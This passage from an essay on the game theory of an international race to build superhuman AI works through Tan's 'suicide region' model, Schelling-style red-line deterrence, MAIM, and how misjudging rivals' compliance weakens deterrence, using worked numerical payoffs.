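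Suppose that two states are racing to launch a superhuman AI. Launching costs 1, and there is an 80% chance that the AI is safe and the winner takes the whole prize. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each state loses 100. With a prize of 10, launching is worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13. Waiting is worth −20, because the rival then launches with the same 20% chance of disaster. The state therefore launches, even though its expected payoff is negative.

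A state will launch whenever the prize is above 1.25. This threshold stays the same if the disaster costs 200, because that loss falls equally on a state that launches and one that waits. Tan calls the range of prizes in which states launch at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25, and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

Deterrence is even harder if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If the state in the example thinks its rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe, waiting is worth −30, and it would launch even if the prize were worthless. So a government that is very afraid of an AI disaster may be especially hard to deter if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

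This is less of a problem for Schelling's kind of threat than it looks. The disaster in Tan's model has no effect on a state's choice only because the state can't escape it by waiting. A state threatened with war over a red line can escape that war by stopping. If launching carried a 10% risk of a war costing 100, and waiting carried none, launching would be worth −23 and waiting would still be worth −20, so the state would wait. Tan proposes something similar, a penalty that falls only on whoever launches.

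Tan's model does show that fear of losing the race makes every threat harder to enforce. The target that valued a month's progress at 1 stopped when the risk of war was 2%. If a month's pause would also let its rival pull ahead, and it counts that as a further loss of 2, it behaves like the target that valued a month at 3 and carries on.

Tan assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, which Fearon would dispute, and that the other side is already racing. In a 2025 report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins. By Tan's account, they found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state even now.

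A guaranteed share of the prize for the loser would also make waiting less frightening. In the example, a promise of 40% would raise the prize needed to trigger a launch from 1.25 to 6.25, and a promise of about 49% would eliminate the suicide region. But a state about to win lasting dominance would find it very hard to convince its rival that it would hand over nearly half.

### A hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues think that poor intelligence about a rival's progress would also make a MAIM-like standoff unstable. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they predict that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

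In the Cuban missile crisis, both sides could stand down once American planes had photographed the missiles leaving. An AI project that has stopped looks much like one that has moved to another building, so suspicion, and with it the risk of war, could continue after the target had complied.

Hendrycks and Khoja could repeat their reply to Arnold, that the race would be dangerous with or without MAIM. But this is awkward for anyone relying on Schelling, because a danger that the race creates anyway gives a builder no reason to stay behind a particular line.

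The reply works better if a shared understanding of red lines changes who faces the risk. Suppose every AI project currently brings its country a 2% monthly risk of war, whether or not it crosses a red line. Staying behind the line then does nothing to reduce a builder's risk. If the risk became 1% for those who stayed behind the line and 3% for those who crossed, staying behind would reduce a builder's expected loss from war by 2 a month. That would deter a builder who would gain 1 a month by crossing. The overall risk of war would also fall if fewer than half of the projects crossed.

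This depends on rivals knowing who has crossed the red line. If they misjudged a quarter of those who complied and a quarter of those who crossed, compliers would face a 1.5% risk of war and crossers 2.5%. The saving from complying would shrink to 1 a month, and the same builder would lose nothing by crossing.
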